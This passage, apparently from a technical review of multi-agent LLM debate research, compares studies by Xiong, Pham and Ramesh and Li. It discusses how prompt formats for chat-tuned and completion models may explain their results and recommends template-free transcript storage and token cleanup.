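Xiong and colleagues called LLaMA a bad debater because it mostly restated which option was more plausible without assessing the other side's argument. The prompts could also explain this. For its first answers, LLaMA got four to seven solved examples, depending on the test. The debate prompt had no solved examples, only instructions and a transcript between "You" and "Me" that ended where "You" should speak next. It also asked for a very short explanation.

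LLaMA-65B responded to another agent when Pham and colleagues gave it examples of revising. In a text debate with LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.0% over three rounds, and agreement between the two models rose from 51.5% to 88.8%. LLaMA-65B is five times as large as the LLaMA-13B model Xiong and colleagues used, so size may account for some of the difference between the two studies. Running LLaMA-13B again with revision examples would separate the effect of size from the effect of the examples.

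Restating an answer can still influence the other agent. When LLaMA-13B debated ChatGPT on a test of cause and effect, ChatGPT gave way in 40% of their disagreements. The debate scored 74.9%, while ChatGPT alone scored 81.5%.

Xiong and colleagues also describe their debates between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 as pairing a chat model with a completion model. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, and it was a completion model only in that programs called it through a completion endpoint. So we can learn little from its debates about models without such training.

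Later work has not filled the gap. *Learning from Self-Debate* starts from Qwen completion models but trains them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and debates before testing them. It studies how to train a debater, and the models it tests are no longer strictly completion models.

### Mixed teams that need different templates

A team that includes both chat-tuned and completion models, or chat-tuned models from different families, can't share one prompt. Xiong and colleagues kept the wording constant and changed the format. ChatGPT got its instructions in a system message and its earlier argument as its own turn, while text-davinci-003 got everything as a single text with speaker labels. Debates among three models were harder to fit into chat roles, so the researchers called the speakers user1, user2 and user3 and told each model which one it was.

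A general solution is to store the debate without a template, as a list of entries, each with the speaker, the round and the text. Before each call, the program builds the agent's prompt from this list, either as chat messages or as a single document.

The program should remove special tokens and thinking sections from a reply before storing it. If a marker from one model's template stays in the text, another model from the same family may process it as the real end of a message, while a model from a different family processes it only as stray characters. The program should also check the context limit separately for each agent, because different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

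Documenting which model versions were used matters as much as the code. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) ran debates between models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They also proposed a successor to CIPHER that copies part of one model's internal state into another's. But they don't say whether the models were completion or chat-tuned, so it is unclear what templates they needed.

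Some of the scores suggest a formatting problem. Alone, Llama-3.2-3B got 11% on college biology and 0% on professional law, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. A debate between it and Llama-3.1-8B scored 71% on biology, 21 points above the larger model alone. Each test had 100 questions, and there was no vote to compare with the debate. The second round may have just given the models another chance to put their answers in a form the program could read. Checking the saved replies would show whether this happened.
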